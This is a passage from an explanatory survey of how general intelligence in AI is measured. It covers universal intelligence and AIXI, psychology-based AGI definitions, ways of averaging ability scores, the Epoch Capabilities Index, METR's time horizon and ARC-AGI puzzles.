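Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of weighting can give even AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed, a score close to zero. AIXI considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward, so it gets the maximum score on its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that gives no reward, forever, to an agent that starts with AIXI's first action, and full reward to an agent that starts with any other. They then choose a weighting that gives this environment, say, 99.9% of the total. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

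The choice of reference machine can also give a bad agent a high score. For any behavior a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that behavior scores as close to the maximum as one likes. The proof uses a machine that gives a very large weight to an environment where any departure from the chosen behavior earns zero reward forever after. Leike and Hutter conclude that scores on the measure are entirely subjective.

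Ruling out such strange machines requires a definition of a natural machine, which is hard to give. Markus Müller looked for one in the lengths of the interpreters between machines, but the mathematical quantity he needed turned out not to exist. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short interpreter to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. The proofs rule out any general guarantee that the choice of machine doesn't matter. They don't show that two ordinary programming languages would rank real agents differently, which researchers can test.

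### Turning the formula into a test

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, even for a simple agent. Confirming an environment's complexity would require ruling out every program shorter than the best one found. Some of those programs may never stop, and Turing proved that no general method can determine which ones will. A researcher who finds a short program therefore knows that the complexity is no greater than its length, but usually cannot prove that no shorter program exists.

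An earlier test, the C-test of José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado (1998), avoids this problem by using a measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time. The test consists of letter sequences like those in IQ tests. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, which continues with d, has a complexity of 14. People have taken the test, with plausible results. Legg and Hutter's main objection is that the test-taker only watches a sequence and never has to act or explore. Calculating complexity this way is also slow. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs.

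Legg and Veness generate programs at random, one bit at a time, and use each program as an environment. The chance of drawing a particular program is 1/8 if it has 3 bits and 1/1,024 if it has 10, so short programs come up more often. A plain average of the agent's rewards then approximates the weighted sum, without any need to calculate complexity.

They used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine and added an instruction for producing random values. They threw out any program that needed more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action, which removes programs that never stop. They also ran each program a second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero. Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs.

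When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected. From worst to best, they were the random agent, one that only tracks the average reward for each action, three versions of a standard learning method, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because it learns slowly. The results changed little when Legg and Veness altered details of the machine, such as the number of symbols it uses or the order in which it outputs rewards and observations. But these were small variations on one machine, and Legg and Veness describe their evidence as a single data point.

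In a related experiment, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and a simple learning program the same small environments with random patterns, and the people did no better than the program. This more plausibly suggests that such environments leave out most of what people are good at, such as language, physical objects and other people, than that people are not very intelligent. Legg and Veness noticed something similar in their own samples, where the shortest programs made dull environments and many of the programs around 30 symbols long seemed incomprehensible.

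One remedy is to choose a narrower set of environments. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) notes that the formula still works when *E* contains only some environments. Legg and Hutter, who invented the measure, have since moved in this direction. *From AGI to ASI*, which they wrote with Genewein and others, uses the measure as theoretical grounding but does not apply it literally. It suggests that one could limit the tasks to those of "current and future human interest", although a strict limit would give up many of the proofs about AIXI. It also defines AGI as reaching the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, a human standard of the kind the measure was meant to avoid.

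### Ten abilities from psychology

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues base their tasks on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, which psychologists built from more than a century of test results, mainly using factor analysis. In this method, researchers give many people many different tests and look for groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. If people who remember lists of digits well also tend to remember lists of words well, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. The model has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad abilities above them, and a single factor of general intelligence at the top.

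One standard version lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and built their ten from the rest. Each is worth up to 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. Their definition deliberately describes kinds of task, with examples, rather than a fixed set of questions, and testers can use the best tests available at the time. The examples for general knowledge include whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread and which continent desertification threatens most. For working memory, the system has to remember a list of digits and update it step by step. For long-term memory storage, it has to recall the gist of a story or film, or repeat a short text exactly after a delay.

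This flexibility makes it harder to train a system on the test. It also means two testers could choose different questions and get different scores for the same system.

Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
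| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained. The scores for speed and for both kinds of long-term memory did not change. Both models are now old, so the table is more useful for understanding the method than for judging current systems.

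### How much the weights matter

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) argues that giving all ten abilities equal weight is a strong claim about their importance, even though it looks neutral. Being unable to store anything new is a more serious limitation than being slow, because it prevents a system from building on its experience, whereas a slow system can still learn and reason. Reynolds therefore suggests basing the weights partly on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people. In an illustrative version, reasoning counts for 14%, general knowledge and mathematics for 13% each, and speed for only 6%.

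Applying Reynolds's weights to the published scores raises GPT-5 from 57% to about 64% and GPT-4 from 27% to about 30%. This is odd, because Reynolds objected that equal weights give too high a score to a model without lasting memory, and the new weights give an even higher one. Memory storage counts for only 7% because the weights come mainly from human data, and healthy adults don't normally differ in whether they can store memories at all.

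How a list divides abilities also affects their weights. The human model treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single broad ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two, so together they make up a fifth of the score. If they were counted together as one of nine equally weighted abilities, GPT-5 would score about 61%.

Deciding what to include makes a bigger difference. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes another score for generality based on the same psychological model. Half of the score is the average of several cognitive abilities, and the other half is sensory and motor ability. A system with perfect cognitive scores and no ability to sense or move would get 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues give movement and touch no weight because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. Both positions are reasonable, and the psychological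 model gives no basis for choosing between them.

The choice of weights affects some conclusions more than others. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, so no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. In the toy case, by contrast, each agent was better at something, so the weights decided the winner. What it takes to reach 100% doesn't depend on the weights either, as long as every ability has some weight, because only a system with full marks on all ten can get there. But how far a system still has to go does depend on the weights, so "57% of the way to AGI" would be a poor reading of GPT-5's score, and Reynolds's advice to report the results under several sets of weights seems right.

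### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a test that does not combine abilities into a total. Their framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception, which is taking in information from the surroundings
- generation, which is producing text, speech or actions
- attention
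- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties.

The list differs a good deal from that of Hendrycks and colleagues, although both teams started from research on human cognition. Psychology narrows down the choice of tasks, but evidently not to a single list. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the score, while Burnell and colleagues want to measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Mathematics is one of the ten abilities in the 2025 definition, but mathematical knowledge is a small part of memory in DeepMind's framework. DeepMind's framework treats social cognition as a full faculty, while the 2025 definition includes understanding other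 people's thoughts as one of five parts of reasoning.

To test a system, researchers would first give it many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate the faculty as far as possible and range from easy to very hard for people. They should also vary in format, because format alone may raise or lower a system's score. The plan includes private items and an outside audit.

A large, representative sample of adults with a secondary education would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier efforts, including one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

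The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. If the sample has 1,000 people and the system does better than 640 of them on the reasoning tasks, it is at the 64th percentile for reasoning. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median on at least one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to beating the best person because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. The 99th percentile still depends on the scores of about ten people in a sample of 1,000.

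Only a minority of people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would do so. The actual share would be higher because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. A system that met this standard would be more evenly capable than most of the people it is compared with.

The paper illustrates the profiles with hypothetical systems and does not score any real ones. A full profile would have been hard to produce, because of the gaps in existing tests for four of the ten faculties:

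- Metacognition tests would have to show whether a system can monitor its own thinking and correct course.
- Attention tests would have to check that it can ignore distractions and still notice an unexpected change.
- Learning tests would have to cover picking up a skill from instruction, from practice and from watching someone else, and then keeping it. Many current systems learn only during training or within a single conversation.
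- Social cognition tests would have to show whether it can read a social situation and respond appropriately.

Good benchmarks did exist for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but many of the best ones were public, so systems may have been trained on the answers. DeepMind said it was working with academic researchers on new held-out tests. The gaps matter most for claims that a system has no serious weaknesses, because those claims require good tests of all ten faculties. One reliable test is enough to show that a system has a serious weakness.

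### Applying human categories to machines

Factor analysis groups tasks according to differences between people, and the same groups may not hold for AI. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a profile unlike that of any healthy adult. Burnell and colleagues expect that some parts of human cognition will be irrelevant to AI and that AI systems will have abilities people lack. For example, some systems can already sense distance directly with lasers, and language models take in text without seeing or hearing it.

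They reply that the faculties describe what a system can do, not how it does it. If people can plan a trip or learn a card game and a system cannot, the system has not matched the range of human ability, however its abilities divide internally. This is a good defense of using the list to look for gaps, but a weaker defense of using a faculty score to predict anything else. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish how the faculties relate to performance on practical tasks.

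Even as a way to look for gaps, a list based on human test scores is incomplete, because factor analysis will not detect an ability that every adult has to about the same degree. A machine may lack exactly these abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for this by including common-sense questions that almost any adult would find trivial.

Tests designed for people can also measure something different in a machine. In 2003, Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed to call an agent intelligent if it excels at all established tests of human intelligence. Legg and Hutter objected that these tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker is not just a collection of special-purpose programs for common IQ questions. This is safe to assume about a person, but a machine built that way could get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless for anything else. DeepMind's framework,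 which Legg co-wrote, has some protection against this, because hidden questions and varied formats make it harder to prepare a separate trick for each task. François Chollet addresses the same concern by defining intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and testing it on unfamiliar problems.

The same score on a memory test can mean different things for a person and a language model. A person who repeats a story from an hour ago must have stored it somehow. A language model may have the whole story in its context window, the text it can read while composing a reply, and lose it when the conversation ends. Reynolds proposes teaching a system something, closing the session, and testing it after a delay without access to the earlier text. Testers could also retest other abilities after a delay. In Reynolds's invented example, a model scores 70% on reasoning problems one day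 and 30% on similar ones the next, so a single test on the first day would show only the 70%.

Tools cause a related problem. If a system can search the web during a history test, its score reflects how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues would give the human sample the same tools, which makes the comparison fair but turns the memory test into a search test for people too. Without the tools, the test would measure memory, but the system tested would no longer be the one people use. Tests drawn from paid work mostly avoid this choice, because clients care about the finished job rather than which mental faculty produced it.

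## Combining many results into one measure

Most researchers combine a system's scores on their chosen tasks into a single number. Google DeepMind's framework instead produces a profile of ten percentiles, which can't rank two models when each is better at something. A single number makes it possible to rank such models and to plot progress over several years, but very different lists of scores can produce the same number.

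### Averages and uneven abilities

The simplest method is the arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by how many there are. A system with 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth gets 90%, the same as a system with 90% on all ten. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The system with 90% on all ten still gets 90%, but the other gets 0% because one of its scores is zero.

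Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. In people, Fourati argues, abilities depend on one another (reasoning needs working memory, for example), and the weakest part of a complex machine often limits the whole. The proposed alternative uses a family of averages. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and an exponent *p*, the average is

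*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, *M*ₚ is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, *M*ₚ approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. If *p* keeps falling, the result approaches the system's lowest score. Fourati's final measure is the average of *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

Fourati applied this to the ten-ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published. GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%. GPT-5's falls from 58% to 24%, mainly because it scored zero for storing memories, so it no longer looks more than halfway to AGI. Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total given earlier.

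A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although the true value is 0, because the calculation replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. Using a thousandth instead would give 31%, and a trillionth would give 4%. Fourati's final measure is much less sensitive to this choice, and would be about 22% with true zeros.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to scores just above zero. If the system with nine perfect abilities improves from 0% to 1% on the tenth, its geometric mean jumps from 0% to 63%. Few tests can reliably distinguish 0% from 1%.

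The penalty also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% for reasoning, but one of the five parts of that score was zero. When Fourati also takes geometric means within each ability, reasoning drops to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights, and vision and hearing drop nearly to zero. Almost any profile contains a zero if the categories are narrow enough. For example, a well-educated adult who can't read music would score zero overall if music reading were a separate item.

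To support the 24% figure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's best version scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, since percentages on unrelated tests have no particular reason to match. The more useful suggestion is to publish the ordinary average next to a stricter one, so that readers can tell from a large gap that the model's abilities are uneven.

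### Measuring generality separately

In *General Intelligence Disentangled via a Generality Metric for Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), José Hernández-Orallo, Bao Sheng Loe, Lucy Cheke and colleagues give each system two numbers, one for capability and one for generality. Both come from a curve that plots the share of tasks a system solves against the tasks' difficulty.

Capability is the area under the curve. Generality depends on how suddenly the curve drops. A perfectly general system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, while a specialized system fails some easy tasks and solves some very hard ones. If ψ(*h*) is the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the system solves, and *C* is its capability, the spread of the curve is

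√(2∫*h*ψ(*h*)d*h* − *C*²),

and generality is 1 divided by the spread.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and tasks of ten kinds are equally common at every level. The first system solves every task of nine kinds and none of the tenth, so it solves 90% of tasks at every level. Its capability is 9, its spread is √(90 − 81), or 3, and its generality is one third. The second system solves tasks of all ten kinds up to difficulty 9 and nothing harder. Its capability is also 9, but its spread is zero, so its generality is infinite. Generality therefore distinguishes two systems that have the same average score.

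Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculated capability and generality for people, other animals and AI systems on several tests, and found that a very specialized individual can still have high capability. The method's weak point is its difficulty scale. If difficulty is based on how many people fail a task, a model that proves theorems but misreads neon signs has low generality. If it is based on how many models fail, reading neon signs counts as hard, and the same model looks more general.

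### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Comparing averages is only fair if all systems took the same tests, and systems released years apart never do. Today's models would get nearly full marks on the tests of 2020, and the hardest current benchmarks are so difficult that the models of 2020 would have scored zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) connects such tests through the models that took more than one of them. If model B beats model A on an old test, and model C beats model B on a newer one, C is probably better than A, even though A and C never took the same test.

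Their statistical model gives every AI model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale. The expected score is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is how quickly scores rise around that point, and it is low when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. With a slope of 1, a gain in capability from 2 to 3 raises the expected score only from 98% to 99% on a benchmark of difficulty −2, but from 38% to 62% on one of difficulty 2.5.

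Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. A program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing those scores. The data don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so both are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a large set of puzzles modeled on the Winograd schemas. For the public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

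| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (by definition) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (by definition) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 6 points a year until reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and by about 14 points a year after that. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. A line fitted to the record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 gives about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was a record and above the earlier trend. That score is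 about five months ahead of the line, but just inside the interval.

Small differences on the index mean little. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, all from the summer of 2026, scored 161.1, 161.6 and 162.5, and the 90% interval for each is about six points wide. Scores can also shift when Epoch AI adds new results, even for models whose own results haven't changed.

Giving a model a single capability score also hides what it is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite. Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as a typical model that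 scores 160 overall, but worse in other areas.

The index works with whole benchmarks rather than single questions, so its result depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, it would count roughly twice, even though the questions were the same. Ho and colleagues would prefer to use results for individual questions, but many developers don't publish them.

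### Why two indexes disagreed about GPT-6 Astra

Claude Fable 5.2 also leads another widely used scale, the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests that the independent company Artificial Analysis runs itself. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, the model scores 65, the highest of 74 models, whose median is 40. The January 2026 version of the index gave equal weight to agent tasks, coding, scientific reasoning and a general group.

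The two indexes rated GPT-6 Astra very differently when OpenAI released it in September 2026. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Epoch AI put it clearly in first place with 169 points, while Artificial Analysis gave it 61, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points less than Claude Fable 5.1. Sol had 161 on Epoch AI's scale, and the eight-point difference is about seven months of progress at the recent rate.

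Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Astra was strong in mathematics, knowledge and puzzles, while Claude Fable 5.1 led on almost all the coding tests. Pixel Magazine notes that Epoch AI had only one coding result for Astra, from a run at a medium reasoning setting. Epoch AI's index treats a model as about as capable on missing tests as on the others, so a missing result doesn't lower its score. If a model is weaker at coding than at mathematics, its score will be too high until the coding results are added.

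On Artificial Analysis's tests, Astra's gains and losses roughly canceled out. Its hallucination rate on a knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%, but it lost about 80 points on a test of office work that uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A player 80 points behind an opponent can expect to win about 39% of the time. Astra also did worse than Sol on customer support for banks, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

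Neither index was wrong, because the size of Astra's overall lead over Sol depends on how much each kind of task counts. Someone choosing a model for office work had good reason to ignore the 169.

Comparisons over a wider range are more reliable. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between Epoch AI's index and a measure built from different benchmarks, across 118 model versions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, used Epoch AI's index to measure how capable the tested models were. Two of its main results kept the same direction when it used Artificial Analysis's index instead, which covered 10,192 of the 18,574 papers.

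A correlation of 0.95 still allows disagreements like the one over Astra. Predicting one measure from the other typically gives an error of about 0.3 standard deviations. The best models were improving by about 1.2 standard deviations a year, so this error equals roughly three months of progress. It hardly matters when comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5, but new models now come out every few weeks, and the difference between successive models is often smaller than the error.

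Artificial Analysis also sometimes revises its list of tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had 66 points in September and its successor has 65 in November, but those scores alone don't show whether the newer model is worse or the tests got harder.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Thomas Kwa, Ben West, Joel Becker and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

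They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. People with suitable skills did the tasks against the clock, and the average time of those who succeeded became the task's length. (For some tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time instead.) Each model then attempted each task several times, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its success rate. If *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task, then

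chance of success = σ(slope × log₂(*h*/*t*)).

Because task length is on a logarithmic scale, each doubling reduces the odds of success by the same factor. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours, meaning it succeeds at half of tasks that long, and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. An 80% chance corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, so the slope times the number of doublings must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, and halving 8 hours 2.3 times gives about 1.6 hours. Someone who needs the model to succeed at least 80% of the time would therefore have to limit it to tasks of about 1.6 hours or less.

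For 99% reliability, the same curve gives a time horizon of less than two and a half minutes. That figure deserves little trust, because one broken task in a hundred could change it completely. METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons, which the data support much better.

The hours in a time horizon are the time a person would need for the task. A model with an 8-hour horizon may finish such a task in twenty minutes, and the measure does not show how long the model can run unattended. The result also depends on whose times are used. When Kwa and colleagues tried a few real tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A model that can do a task that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore save an experienced employee only an hour.

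In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs that the doubling time in 2024 was closer to four months. In February 2026 METR initially estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. METR called the measurement extremely noisy because the model had nearly saturated the test tasks.

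The interval is wide because finding the 50% point requires tasks that the model often fails. METR had already enlarged its collection in January from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 longer than eight hours, up from 14. If a model solves most of those 31, a 20-hour horizon and a 90-hour horizon fit the results almost equally well. The lower end of the interval is more informative because the collection had plenty of tasks around six hours long.

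The problem is worse for current models. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174. If the relationship still held, Fable's horizon would be about 14 times as long as Opus's, or around 200 hours (five working weeks). Confirming this would take many tasks of that length, and timing three people on one of them would require 600 hours of skilled work.

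### Is there one general ability?

Epoch AI's index and METR's horizon each describe a model's ability with one number. This makes most sense if models that do well on one test also do well on the others. Researchers have used factor analysis to check whether they do. Psychologists used the same method to build the model of human abilities behind the ten-ability definition of AGI.

In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analyzed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in their scores. In people, the general factor usually explains about 40% to 50%. A later study of 591 models and 12 tests by Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) again found a strong general factor, plus a smaller one that combined knowledge with reading and writing.

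Other analyses needed more factors. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023), covered 29 models and 27 tasks and found that three factors, corresponding to reasoning, comprehension and basic language modeling, fitted better than one. *Observational Scaling Laws*, by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024), applied a related method, principal component analysis, to publicly available models. The first component explained about 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%.

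Ho and colleagues describe a similar analysis by Greg Burnham of essentially the same data. Two components explained most of the variation, and the first roughly matched Ho and colleagues' capability scale. Burnham named the second "Claudiness", because models that scored high on it were good at coding and poor at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often were at the time.

So one number summarizes the existing results quite well, but it is less clear that this reveals a single underlying ability. These samples contain small, old models alongside large, new ones, and the larger models are better at almost everything. If researchers gave the same tests to children aged five to fifteen, one factor would explain most of the differences too, and it would mostly be age. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between a model's size and its general factor, so size is only part of the explanation.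 Many models on public leaderboards are also modified copies of a few originals, so 1,232 models provide much less independent evidence than 1,232 people would.

Comparing only the best models from a single month would be a harder test of the idea. Those models are similar in overall strength, so differences in specialization should stand out more. The disagreement over GPT-6 Astra looks like an example of this.

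Factor analysis misses any ability that every tested model lacks, which could include storing new memories, just as it misses abilities that all adults share. Epoch AI's method has the same problem, because a benchmark on which every model scores near zero gives very little information about which model is better. A model's index can therefore keep rising while one of the abilities needed for AGI stays at zero. Fourati's average would show this immediately, despite its trouble with zeros.

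### What one point is worth

Ten points on a benchmark may not represent the same amount of progress at the bottom of the scale as at the top, because the designer decides which tasks go in. If a fifth of the tasks depend on the same trick, a model that learns it will gain twenty points in one step, which will look like a sudden leap on a chart. On this view, benchmark scores can put models in order, but the size of a gain and the shape of a curve mean very little. Combining many benchmarks may not help, because designers tend to favor similar subjects and levels of difficulty, so twenty benchmarks with the same trend might provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

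Part of the reply is that the unit on Epoch AI's scale has a definite meaning. On a given benchmark, each extra unit of capability on the original scale multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, wherever the model starts. When the slope is 1, the factor is about 2.7. Both gains in the earlier example, from 98% to 99% and from 38% to 62%, multiply the odds by 2.7. The scale therefore corrects for scores bunching up near 0% and 100%, but this doesn't address the complaint about which benchmarks were included.

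A stronger reply is that the scale predicts time horizon, which has a more natural unit. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts capability into a time horizon, using about 60% of the models with METR results. On the remaining models, it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Individual benchmarks used in the same way explained a median of 62%, across the 18 with enough data. The formula for the combined scale implies that, on the trend at the time, the horizon was growing about 7.6-fold a year, doubling about every four months. Genewein and colleagues call this way of combining benchmarks a sound framework for extrapolating capabilities.

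Even horizons measured in hours of human work can depend on the choice of tasks. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the horizons of seven models that METR had measured on both its original tasks and its enlarged set. Each doubling on the original tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the enlarged set, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If one model's horizon was four times as long as another's on the original tasks, it would typically be more than five times as long on the enlarged set. The sample is small, but the result suggests that changing the tasks can change the apparent speed of progress.

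The agreement between the two scales may also come partly from shared subject matter. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures. It found strong evidence of one in Epoch AI's index, METR's horizon and a mathematics index, all of which rely heavily on programming or mathematics, where computers can grade the answers. It found no speed-up in the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a speed-up. Ho and colleagues had found that their own method for detecting a speed-up gave a false alarm 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data without one.

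These scales work best for comparing models that are far apart, or rates of progress measured with the same set of tests. They are poor measures of the distance left to AGI. Epoch AI's index, for example, has no maximum and no point that marks human level. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

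## Testing AI on unfamiliar problems with ARC-AGI

Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon measure what a model can already do, however much training that took. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. With the paper, Chollet released a set of visual puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, the foundation he later started with Mike Knoop, added ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in 2026.

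### Skill and what it costs

Chollet considers skill a poor guide to intelligence because developers can produce it by writing their own knowledge into a system, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by letting the system practice far more than any person could. OpenAI's Dota system practiced for the equivalent of 45,000 years, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

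Chollet's formula therefore gives a system less credit for a skill if it started with more of the necessary knowledge or needed more practice. It uses three quantities, each measured as a share of the information in a complete solution to the task:

- Priors are the part of the solution that the system already has before it starts to learn the task.
- Experience is the new, relevant information that it receives while learning. Repeated or irrelevant examples add nothing.
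- Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that the practice examples do not reveal. More exactly, it is the part missing from the shortest program that handles all the practice examples.

For each task, the formula divides generalization difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, then multiplies the result by the skill level reached and the value of that skill. The system's intelligence is the average of these values over all tasks in a chosen range and over the courses of practice that could lead to each skill.

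Suppose a complete solution takes 100 bits, and the shortest program that handles the practice examples supplies 60 of them. The generalization difficulty is then 0.4. System A starts with 10 of the 100 bits and gains 30 from practice, so its ratio is 0.4/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1. System B starts with 40 bits and gains another 40, so its ratio is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4), or 0.5. If both become equally good at the task, A counts as twice as intelligent on it. If the test had only repeated the practice examples, the generalization difficulty would be zero, and both systems would score zero however well they did.

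Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, because the amounts of information are Kolmogorov complexities, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. Nor can anyone work out how much of a solution a large language model had before it saw the task. Chollet's puzzles avoid the calculation by making conditions roughly equal for everyone. All test-takers see the same few examples, so they have the same experience with each puzzle. The puzzles draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be inside or outside one another, so a large vocabulary or knowledge of chemistry should not help. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on the others should not help much. This last condition is the hardest to guarantee for a system that may have trained on millions of similar puzzles.

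### Puzzles on a grid

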